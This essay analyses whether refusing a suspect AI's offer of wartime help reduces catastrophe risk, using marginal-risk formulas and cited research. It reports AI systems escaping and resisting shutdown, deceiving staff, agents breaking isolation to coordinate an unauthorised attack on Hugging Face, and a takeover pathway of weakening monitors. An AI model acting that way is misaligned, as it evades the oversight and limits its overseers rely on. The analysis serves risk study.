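# Whether refusing a suspect AI's help reduces the risk of AI catastrophe

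## What is the choice, and what would it mean for refusal to reduce the risk?

An AI system with aims hostile to humanity might need human help to pursue them, and the easiest people to recruit may be those who are losing to other people. Researchers who study AI takeover have examined a scenario in which the system offers to help a losing government, or perhaps a company or an army, beat its rival in return for computing power and protection. The people who receive the offer may well suspect that accepting it could lead to an AI takeover. How much refusing would reduce the risk depends on whether the AI could reach its goal without them and whether someone else would accept.

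Suppose that state A is losing a war to state B. An AI system that has escaped from a company in B contacts A's leaders and offers them weapon designs, cyberattacks on B's networks and help running the army. In return, A would have to provide a large data centre under military guard and a factory whose workers would build robots to the AI's specifications. The company has announced that it tried to shut the system down after catching it deceiving its staff. A's intelligence service thinks this is probably true, though a company in B would have reason to say it even if it were false. The AI also tells A's leaders that it could offer the same deal tomorrow to C, a third state that has its own quarrel with B and its own data centres.

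A is a *faction*, meaning any organised group that wants to defeat a human rival. The system is a *suspect AI*, meaning a capable AI whose aims A has reason to think may be hostile to humanity. To *enlist* it is to take its help and give something in return. If C enlists the AI after A has refused, C is a *substitute*.

The offer is close to one that Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, described to Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman had in mind countries on bad terms with the leading powers, such as North Korea, and also China or Russia if the United States were ahead. An escaped AI would ask them for infrastructure and workers and offer technology in return. Because they would have trouble trusting it, it might start with technology whose benefits they could check at once. It could add that if they declined, the leading powers would press on or some other government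 would take the deal. Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI would combine arguments, gifts and threats more skillfully than the best human negotiators.

The same offer appears at greater length in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from early 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. An AI named Agent-4, which the US president has ordered shut down, writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It concedes that they are right not to trust it completely, promises to bring them level with the US for a while, and warns that those who decline will fall behind those who accept. More than a dozen governments begin using it for low-stakes tasks. Within weeks, many of them have put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. The scenario illustrates how small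 the first step might look, though a story is not evidence of what real leaders would do.

### What A would be dealing with

Engineers train AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and training can instil goals that nobody chose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system *misaligned* when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society as a whole. One cause is a training goal that is a poor proxy for what people wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Another cause is learning the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored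 it and went to the old spot.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) ties misalignment to what a system's developers or deployers intended. By that test, an AI that deserted its makers in B out of sympathy for A would be misaligned, but A might welcome it. In the AI Futures story, Agent-4 makes roughly this case for itself, telling foreign leaders that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. A has to fear a narrower kind of misalignment, in which the AI's aims set it against human beings in general, including A's own citizens. From here on, *catastrophe* means that humans permanently lose control to the AI or that the AI causes mass death. Bengio and colleagues report wide disagreement about how likely this is. Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch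 the danger in time.

A hostile AI would want allies partly because people can bomb or unplug its servers. Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the objective itself; control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons; the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough; and a way to carry on without humans afterwards. A could supply a good part of each of these except the objective. Shulman compares this to the conquistadors, who reached the Aztec empire in very small bands and recruited local groups with grievances against it. Locals made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that brought the empire down, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them too. The example is decent evidence that recruiting allies this way can work, but it is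 poor evidence of how often it does, because it is a single conquest picked for having succeeded.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A's decision probably doesn't change the propensity, but it greatly affects the setting. Bengio and colleagues divide the setting into the importance of the systems the AI touches, the resources and channels it can reach, and the actions it has permission to take. A's data centre is a resource, and authority over missile targeting is a permission in a very important system. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* treats the danger as the same kind posed by a disloyal employee, who does harm through access that the organisation granted.

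A might hope that the AI would keep the deal for as long as it benefited from doing so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI determined to preserve itself would probably keep a deal only until it could take over. Deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that balance may not exist with a sufficiently intelligent and autonomous AI.

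*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related result in a formal model, where θ is the AI's independence of humans and x is the share of the proceeds that humans need to do no worse than without a deal. If the AI does not care about people, exchange can leave them better off only while θ is below 1 − x, and even then the outcome depends on the AI's bargaining power. In that case the human payoff does not depend on how capable the AI is. Independence removes the protection, and a guarded data centre with a robot factory attached would go some way towards making an AI independent.

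### Why the same acceptance can look grave or slight

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety standard that defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity. In A's case the severity is fixed at catastrophe, so only the probability can change. *Absolute risk* is the total chance of catastrophe, whoever causes it. *Marginal risk* is how much higher or lower the chance of catastrophe is with some act than under a stated *baseline*. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for new AI models and lists several possible baselines, such as the state of the world at an earlier date or a competitor's model. A's leaders need a *counterfactual baseline*, which is what would happen if they refused.

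Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if nobody enlists the AI, because it might cause one on its own. If A enlists it, the chance is 30%. If C enlists it instead, the chance is 28%, because C is slightly smaller and has less to hand over.

The absolute risk after A accepts is 30%, whichever baseline is used. If no one would otherwise enlist the AI, A's acceptance adds 25 percentage points, which makes it an extremely grave decision. If C would otherwise enlist it tomorrow, A's acceptance adds 2 points, even though the data centre and robots are the same.

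*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the 2 percentage points would mean about 160 million expected deaths.

Most risk work takes its baseline from the world before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI language models, then how much they add, but it makes an exception for loss-of-control scenarios, where there is no background rate of AI takeovers to use as a baseline. A therefore has to guess what C would do. Unless A knows C's answer, its baseline has to be a mixture of "no one" and "C", weighted by how likely C is to accept.

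C's leaders can make the same calculation. If they take A's acceptance as their baseline, they compare a 28% risk if they enlist the AI with 30% if they don't, and conclude that enlisting it would make the world 2 points safer. Each government can then feel fairly comfortable accepting. The chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to about 30%, and most of that rise is missing from both governments' calculations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises this worry about AI companies, each of which might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The problem can also build up over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each new model with the riskiest ones already available, every model may look only slightly more dangerous while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

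A and C might both accept the AI's help. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* dismisses marginal risk as an excuse, and gives the example of a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Opening a second identical laboratory would raise the monthly chance to nearly 2%. This objection is strong when risks add up, but weaker when one party replaces another. An AI is software, so it can run in two countries at once. Agent-4 has copies of itself posted all over the internet so that any government with enough computers can host it. If C will enlist the AI whatever A does, A's acceptance adds to the risk, more like opening a second laboratory than replacing the first.

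### The replacement argument

A minister in A who wants to accept could argue as follows.

1. Either the AI can cause a catastrophe without a human ally, or it needs one.
2. If it can do so alone, A's refusal will not stop it.
3. If it needs an ally, C will enlist it once A has refused.
4. Catastrophe is about as likely through an alliance with C as through an alliance with A.
5. So A's refusal does little to lower the chance of catastrophe.
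6. Refusing means losing the war to B.
7. So A should accept.

Premises 3 and 4 make up the *replacement argument*, that refusal achieves little because a substitute would accept. Premise 2 is a separate claim, that the AI could act anyway, with no human help. Premise 3 is about what the government of C will decide, and evidence for either premise is rarely evidence for the other. For example, a report that C's cabinet has split over the offer is relevant to premise 3 but not to whether the AI could run a chip factory. The phrase "it will happen anyway" covers both claims, which makes it easy to answer a doubt about one with a reason for the other.

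The first two premises also treat the AI's ability to cause a catastrophe alone as all-or-nothing, when it comes in degrees. With the numbers above, the AI "can" cause a catastrophe alone, in that it has a 5% chance of doing so. A's refusal would not rule that out, but if C stayed out too, it would reduce the risk by 25 percentage points. It is also a little odd for an AI that needs no help to offer so much for it, although help might let it succeed sooner or more surely.

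Someone could accept premise 5 without accepting the conclusion. Doing little still has some effect, and the premises include no rule for when an effect is small enough to make taking part acceptable.

### Three questions that A's leaders could confuse

Whether refusal lowers the total risk is a factual question, answered by comparing the world with refusal to the world without it. Whether refusal is in A's interest and whether it is right are two separate questions. The minister's argument covers all three in seven lines.

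Risk managers already have terms for part of this. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard concerned with harm to people, society and infrastructure, with ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. A general staff using ISO 31000 would consider the prospect of victory over B as well as the harm that might follow, while one using Guide 51 would consider only the harm.

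How much refusal reduces the risk doesn't determine whether it is in A's interest or whether it is right. If C would never accept the AI's help, A's refusal lowers the total risk by 25 points but loses A the war, and leaders who expect to be hanged after a defeat may accept anyway. If C is certain to accept, refusal lowers the risk by only 2 points, but A may still be better off refusing, since the AI's promises could be worthless and accepting would let it into the army's own networks. Better estimates of the risk would not settle whether refusal is right. One person could think it wrong to arm an enemy of humanity even when refusing changes nothing, while another could think A's leaders owe their first duty to the citizens B is bombing.

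Good estimates would help with the question of fact, but they are hard to make. No faction is known to have struck a bargain of this kind with a suspect AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* relies heavily on historical frequencies and case studies, and there are none for A's decision, so estimates have to draw on other kinds of evidence. Game theory can show what follows if A and C have certain incentives, but not whether they have them. History contains real refusals with known results, but the partner refused was always human. Experiments on moral choice offer evidence about how people act when they believe someone else would do the harm anyway, though the stakes are far lower than in a war. The closest current parallel is the dispute over whether one AI company should stop while its competitors continue. It involves real rivals and a technology that many of them say they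 fear, but a company can inspect and retrain its own system, while A would have little more than the AI's word.

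## How is the difference made by a refusal calculated?

A's leaders can work out which quantities matter, and how they combine, before they have good estimates of any of them. The simplest calculation needs four probabilities, all covering the same period, say the next twenty years:

- *a* is the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe with no human ally.
- *q* is the chance that a substitute, such as C, enlists the AI after A has refused.
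- *r1* is the chance that A's alliance with the AI leads to catastrophe, supposing that the AI does not cause one alone.
- *r2* is the same chance for C's alliance.

The 30% and 28% in the earlier example were total risks, which included the 5% chance of the AI causing a catastrophe alone. Without that part, r1 is about 26% and r2 is about 24%.

### If only one side can have the AI

The easiest case is *exclusive acceptance*, where A's enlisting the AI keeps everyone else from enlisting it. If A accepts, a catastrophe can happen in two ways. The AI may cause one alone, with probability a. If it does not, which has probability 1 − a, the alliance may still lead to one, with probability r1. This gives

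risk if A accepts = a + (1 − a) × r1

If A refuses, the AI may still cause a catastrophe alone. Otherwise two things have to happen: C has to enlist the AI, and C's alliance has to end in catastrophe. This gives

risk if A refuses = a + (1 − a) × q × r2

When A's leaders subtract one from the other, the a at the front cancels, and they get

reduction in risk from refusing = (1 − a) × (r1 − q × r2)

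Refusing makes the world safer if the result is positive and more dangerous if it is negative. With the earlier figures, the formula gives the same 2 points as before if C is certain to accept, and 13.5 points if C has a 50% chance of accepting.

The AI's ability to act alone now appears only in the factor 1 − a. If the AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe alone, refusal has half the effect it would have against an AI that was helpless without allies. At 90%, it has a tenth of the effect. Because the factor is between 0 and 1, it can shrink the reduction in risk but cannot turn it into an increase. A minister who says that the AI will succeed anyway therefore has a reason to think refusal achieves little, but not that it does harm. However, the formula uses the same a whether A accepts or refuses. If a rejected AI would try something desperate that it would not have tried with A's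 support, the two values differ and no longer cancel.

Refusal can increase the risk when a substitute is likely, but only if q × r2 is greater than r1. Since q is at most 100%, C's alliance has to be more dangerous than A's. It must be more than twice as dangerous if C has a 50% chance of accepting, and more than 1.25 times as dangerous if the chance is 80%. If both alliances are equally dangerous, refusal reduces the risk by (1 − a) × r1 × (1 − q), which approaches zero as C's acceptance becomes certain but is never negative.

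If an alliance with C is about as dangerous as one with A, as the replacement argument assumes, then the argument can show at most that refusing is useless. Anyone who claims that refusing makes things worse also needs evidence that C would handle the AI worse than A.

Restraint can also backfire in a way this formula does not capture. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading AI power and a follower that starts six months behind. One policy in the model caps monthly risk, which makes the leader slow down whenever its systems become too dangerous. If the follower is ignored, the cap lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. If the follower races, the same cap raises the chance that either power causes a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous. This gives the follower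 time to catch up, so two very capable programmes run side by side for longer.

Gan offers these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and slowing down is different from turning down an ally. Still, the result is a useful warning that a faction can lower its own contribution to the danger while the total danger rises. The reversal in Gan's model comes from timing, which the four-part formula leaves out.

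### If the AI can help both sides

Exclusive acceptance is a strong assumption about software. A could demand that the AI work for nobody else, but would struggle to check whether a copy was running in C's data centre. So suppose instead that C is equally likely to enlist the AI whether A accepts or refuses. If A accepts, there could then be two alliances, either of which could end in catastrophe.

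How much the extra alliance adds depends on whether the two would fail in the same circumstances. They might be independent, meaning that the failure of one would not make the failure of the other any more likely. The world then avoids catastrophe only if the AI does not cause one alone, A's alliance does not cause one, and C either stays out or has an alliance that does not cause one. This gives

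risk if A accepts = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − r1) × (1 − q × r2)

Subtracting the risk after refusal leaves a reduction of (1 − a) × r1 × (1 − q × r2), which cannot be negative.

The opposite extreme is full overlap, where the more dangerous alliance would end in catastrophe in every situation where the safer one would. If C's alliance is more dangerous than A's, A's adds risk only when C stays out, and the reduction is (1 − a) × (1 − q) × r1. If A's alliance is at least as dangerous as C's, C's joining adds no risk once A has accepted, and the reduction is the same as under exclusive acceptance.

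Suppose instead that a is 10%, q is 80%, r1 is 20% and r2 is 30%. C is now both likely to accept and more dangerous than A, so these numbers are about as favorable to the minister as a reasonable person might make them.

| Assumption | Risk if A accepts | Risk if A refuses | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one side can have the AI | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28.0% | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 31.6% | Raises risk by 3.6 points |
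| Both can have it, independent risks | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 45.3% | 31.6% | Lowers risk by 13.7 points |
| Both can have it, full overlap | 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 35.2% | 31.6% | Lowers risk by 3.6 points |

The risk after refusal is the same in every row because the assumptions differ only in what happens after acceptance. The repeated 3.6 is a coincidence. With the same estimates of all four probabilities, A's leaders would conclude that refusing is mildly harmful if they think they can keep the AI to themselves, and clearly helpful if they think they can't.

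The two risks are probably somewhere between independent and fully overlapping. They are correlated because A and C would be dealing with the same AI, so if it is hostile to humanity, it is hostile in both countries. But the correlation is weaker because each country would hand over different things and guard them differently.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe through A and a 75% chance through C. Those figures give the same r1 and r2 as before. If the safeguards in the two countries fail independently, the chance that at least one alliance ends in catastrophe, given that both exist, is 35%. Refusal then lowers the total risk by 7.2 points. Whatever the relation between the two risks, the answer stays between 3.6 points, for full overlap, and 18 points, for alliances that would never both fail in the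 same circumstances. (This range assumes that C's decision to accept is unrelated to whether the AI is in fact dangerous.)

People who design safety measures usually worry that correlated failures make disaster more likely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, where a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 10%. With two alliances, one failure is enough for disaster, so correlation lowers the total risk. It also makes A's refusal less valuable, because C's acceptance would lead to disaster in many of the cases where A's would.

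A's acceptance might also partly exclude C. The AI might give A priority, or A might use its new weapons to threaten C's data centres. For refusal to raise the risk in this example, A's acceptance would have to cut C's chance of enlisting the AI from 80% to below about 17% if the risks are independent, or below 40% if they overlap fully. But A's acceptance could easily make C more likely to accept, because C would now fear A. If it made C certain to accept, and the risks were independent, A's refusal would lower the total risk by 18 percentage points.

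The main version of Gan's model makes an assumption similar to exclusivity, that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes the most advanced system. Gan stipulates this rather than deriving it. In another version, the follower's programme runs to completion whatever the leader does. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% in the main version, but only from 99% to 94% in the other. The leader's extra caution protects everyone only if finishing first also ends the danger from the follower. A faction that enlists the AI to keep it out of worse hands relies on the same sort of assumption.

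### Why everyone's contribution can look small

A's leaders might face several possible substitutes instead of one. The more there are, the less any single refusal seems to matter, even when the total danger is enormous. An example comes from the comments under *marginal risk is bs*, the post in which the AI researcher David Krueger compared AI developers to badly secured virus laboratories. He had reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total.

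A commenter disagreed and described three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first developer to succeed has a 10% chance of having made its AI safe, in which case that AI prevents any dangerous successor. Otherwise everyone dies. At least one of the three succeeds 99.2% of the time, and 90% of those cases are fatal, so the chance that everyone dies is 89.28%.

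| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points to a risk of almost 90% because the outcome is *overdetermined*, meaning several causes are present and any one of them would be enough. Removing one usually leaves another that is sufficient.

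But the three developers are identical, so any of them can count itself as the third. Each can take the other two as given, as A and C did, and conclude that its own work adds 2.88 points. Those contributions sum to 8.64 points, while stopping all three would remove 89.28. Each developer's arithmetic is correct, but only for the case where that developer stops and the others carry on.

Overdetermination also depends on the risks being high. If each developer had a 5% chance of building the AI instead of 80%, the first would add 4.5 points and the third about 4.1. A third developer that will probably fail therefore adds more risk than one that will probably succeed, because the other two are less likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. For A, the replacement argument is thus most persuasive when the situation is already close to hopeless.

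The example also assumes exclusivity, because a safe AI that arrives first protects the world from the rest. Without that protection, each developer would have an independent 72% chance of killing everyone, and the third would add about 5.6 percentage points to the total risk instead of 2.88.

Assigning each catastrophe to whoever caused it first doesn't show how much a refusal would reduce the risk. Gan assigns catastrophes this way for two countries racing at full speed, and of the 80% total risk, 67 points come from the leader and 13 from the follower. Gan warns that these shares are not marginal effects. Removing the leader would reduce the total risk by less than 67 points, because the follower could still cause a catastrophe later. A's leaders need to know how much refusing would change the total risk if they want to know what it would accomplish.

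### What the three-developer example leaves out

The developers might not succeed or fail independently, because they use similar methods. If one finds a way to build the dangerous AI, the others probably can too. In the extreme case where they all succeed or all fail, the chance of doom is 72% however many developers there are. Krueger granted this point in a footnote to the post. Correlation is a fair objection to the example's numbers, but it makes a single refusal look even less effective.

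There is some evidence that systems from different companies make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing would produce 33%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Wrong answers on a test are very different from hostile aims, so this is only weak evidence about catastrophes, but it does make it unsafe to assume by default that systems fail independently.

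A more serious omission is coordination. The figure of 2.88 points is based on the other two developers carrying on regardless, but all three might be able to stop together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing laboratories with the same three under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with racing and 6% under the common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

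Theorists disagree about whether rivals would restrain themselves without an enforced rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, and going faster than safety research allows exposes both to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be an equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about a race to deploy first. Because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so making it worse does not deter anyone. A's refusal could make far more difference than the basic formula implies if it helped bring about joint restraint, but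 these models do not show how likely that is.

The example also assumes that each developer behaves the same way as others join, but new competitors may make everyone less careful. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan set up the comparison so that the total danger would stay the same if every laboratory kept the same share of its computing power on research. The 22-point rise from two laboratories to three therefore comes entirely from the laboratories racing harder.

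That is much larger than 2.88 points, though it depends heavily on Gan's choice of inputs. Gan sets the strength of competition so that three laboratories put half of their computing power into research. In an alternative version of the model, each laboratory adds a fixed danger of its own, and the laboratories may then race less hard as more of them join. The total risk still rises with each added laboratory in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five laboratories.

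Similarly, if factions A and C both had the AI's help, each might hand over more to it than planned to stay ahead of the other. Accepting would then create the risk r1 and also raise r2, so refusing would reduce the risk by more than the table for A and C suggests.

### How much each estimate matters

The next table starts from the same invented numbers for A and C and raises one estimate at a time by 10 percentage points. Each entry shows how many percentage points refusal takes off the total risk, so a minus sign means that refusal raises the risk.

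| Change | Only one side can have the AI | Both can, independent risks | Both can, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.6 | +13.7 | +3.6 |
| a from 10% to 20% | −3.2 | +12.2 | +3.2 |
| q from 80% to 90% | −6.3 | +13.1 | +1.8 |
| r1 from 20% to 30% | +5.4 | +20.5 | +5.4 |
| r2 from 30% to 40% | −10.8 | +12.2 | +3.6 |

The danger of A's own alliance has a large effect in every column, while the danger of C's alliance does only if A can keep the AI to itself. People usually argue about C's chance of accepting. Changing it by 10 points has a fairly modest effect, although the estimate could be off by far more than that. Moving from exclusive acceptance to two independent alliances changes the result by about 17 points, more than any other change in the table.

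A's leaders know what they would hand over and how they would guard it, and they can lower r1 by handing over less. They cannot directly observe whether the AI is hostile, which affects both r1 and r2. But if acceptance is exclusive, they do not need to know the chance of hostility to work out whether refusal reduces the risk. A hostile AI would be hostile in either country, so that chance multiplies both risks and drops out of the comparison. The answer then depends only on q and on how many times more dangerous C's alliance is than A's, which A's leaders could estimate by comparing the two countries' safeguards. They would still need the chance of hostility to calculate how much refusal changes the risk.

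To estimate q, A's intelligence service could study C's politics and its quarrel with B. It should also count the other candidates, because if five states each had an independent 30% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one did would be 83%. More candidates could also raise r2, since one of them may be more reckless. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race between teams developing AI, finds that a larger group is more likely to include a team that ignores safety, and that this team then wins. A's intelligence service should therefore estimate q and r2 together.

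The chance that the AI succeeds alone is harder to estimate, because it depends on abilities that the AI has reason to hide. But unless A's choice affects that chance, a wrong estimate changes only the calculated size of the difference that refusing makes, not its direction.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how experts can make estimates when data are scarce. After a scenario is split into steps, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts guess alone, discuss their answers and guess again. A computer then draws values from the resulting ranges many times to produce a spread of possible risks instead of a single number.

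To check the process, the researchers asked one cybersecurity expert to estimate twelve probabilities and planted false values, with false reasons, for three of them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging for estimates about cyberattacks, which can be compared with many past cases. An expert judging A's offer would have no past cases to compare it with, and might find a false number as believable as a true one.

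Another problem is that A's government is losing a war and wants a particular answer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies can exploit uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result they want, and suggests having separate assessors judge separate steps. A could have one group estimate C's chance of accepting and another compare the safeguards, without telling either what the other had found. This would make it harder to push the total below zero, though a determined minister could still do so by choosing the groups.

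When estimates are this poor, testing a decision against many possible values may be better than looking for the single best one. Ziosi and colleagues describe one such method, Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, and note that its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested. Suppose A's experts can only say that a lies between 5% and 30%, q between 50% and 90%, r1 between 10% and 40%, and r2 between 10% and 50%. If acceptance is exclusive, refusal could lower or raise the risk by as much as 33 percentage points, so the calculation is not much help. If both sides can have the AI and the risks are independent, refusal lowers the risk by between 4 and 36 points, whichever values in these ranges are right.

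With ranges that wide, A's leaders would learn more by finding out whether they could keep the AI away from C than by refining their guess about C's cabinet. This would be hard, because they would have to show that no copy of the AI was running on any computer outside their control.

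## Could the AI succeed without this ally?

The minister's second premise was that A's refusal cannot stop an AI that can cause a catastrophe alone. In the formula, *a* is the chance that it would do so, and the higher *a* is, the less difference refusing makes. To estimate *a*, A's leaders have to ask what the AI would get from them and whether it could get that another way.

A human ally could supply computing power, money and access to closed computer systems, which an AI can also look for over the internet. An ally could also supply physical labour, armed force, legal cover and public legitimacy. The AI needs people or machines in the physical world for these, and there is much less evidence about whether it could get them.

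An AI that acts alone in this sense may still use a lot of human help. If it hid on a company's computers, it would run on chips and electricity that people unknowingly provided. It might also work with other AIs. Both possibilities count towards a, because neither requires a deal with A or C.

### What an AI can get through a computer

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an AI would have to earn money, copy itself onto new computers and adapt to changing conditions to keep running without a human sponsor. If it succeeded in copying itself, no single party could easily shut it down.

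AI models' ability to copy themselves has advanced quickly. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining resources and staying on a new computer for a long time. The models succeeded at many of the steps, but the researchers concluded that none was a credible threat yet. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that even models anyone can download could complete the whole process against simple test targets. Starting a copy on an easy target is still much easier than keeping it running for years while the computer's owner looks for it.

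Other work from early 2026 suggests that staying in place was the harder part. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could not yet operate alone for as long as a loss of control would probably require, because they failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, which evaluates AI models, examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

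AI agents don't yet seem good at earning money on their own. *OpenLife* (2026) ran several agents for months, with the aim that they would eventually cover their own costs. On day 85, one of them sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned on its own initiative. The researchers were still paying most of the bills. Another agent accepted a login key from an unsolicited email and used it before checking who had sent it, so an AI that relies on strangers for money may also be vulnerable to scams. But $5 is a poor guide to how much a hostile AI could raise, because it might steal.

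The evidence on access to closed systems is much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network, without human help, in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts this at 12 out of 12 runs for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older one. The newer model's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

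AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small and unlike most real ones, and that no person or AI was responding to the attack. The lack of defenders matters most for A's purposes. An AI that wanted to use someone else's data centre for years would have to keep control of it while the owners tried to remove the AI, but the test ended when the AI got in.

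AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks also attacked a real organisation in July 2026, breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

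This makes the February judgment about long tasks look less reassuring, because a group can carry on a project after individual agents stop. However, the agents were running on computers that OpenAI was paying for, so the incident doesn't show that they could have obtained computers of their own. They also seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and these were often unreliable. Their investigation also didn't cover a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

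### From breaking in to holding power

None of these results shows an AI keeping control of a factory or territory. An intruder in a power station's computers might be able to shut the station down, but repairing a turbine takes physical work, and the owners can cut the cables or send in soldiers.

An AI with money could hire people who did not know whom they were working for. That might be enough to move some equipment, but a factory full of robots would be hard to build without anyone asking questions, unless a government restricted access to the site. The AI might also take over some weapons through their software, but it would then have to stop the crews from disconnecting them. The crews would probably cooperate if A's government ordered them to.

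Legal cover and legitimacy are harder still to get by hacking. An AI generally can't own a building or sign a lease in its own name. It could use a front company, but the police can raid a company, while they would not raid a data centre guarded by A's army. Civil servants and soldiers obey A's government because they recognise its authority. An AI could forge an order or win over some followers, but the 2026 tests did not measure whether it could get a whole state to obey it.

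A's protection is unreliable because A is losing a war with B, and B could bomb the data centre as soon as it was found. If C hosted the AI instead, B would have to start a second war to bomb it, so C might be the more useful ally even though it has less to give the AI.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how AI agents might gain physical power without such a deal. They would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. The company would hand over more and more of its work until the agents controlled the company. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems so completely that the agents could seize power through them.

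Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, thinks AI will probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps are much more speculative, because people would have to keep missing what was happening while handing over more authority. If Cotra is right, A could turn down the escaped AI and still lose control to another AI it had bought for its army. Avoiding that would take a separate decision about which systems the army uses.

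Mass death might be easier to cause than a lasting loss of human control, because the AI would not have to stay in control afterwards. But an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive.

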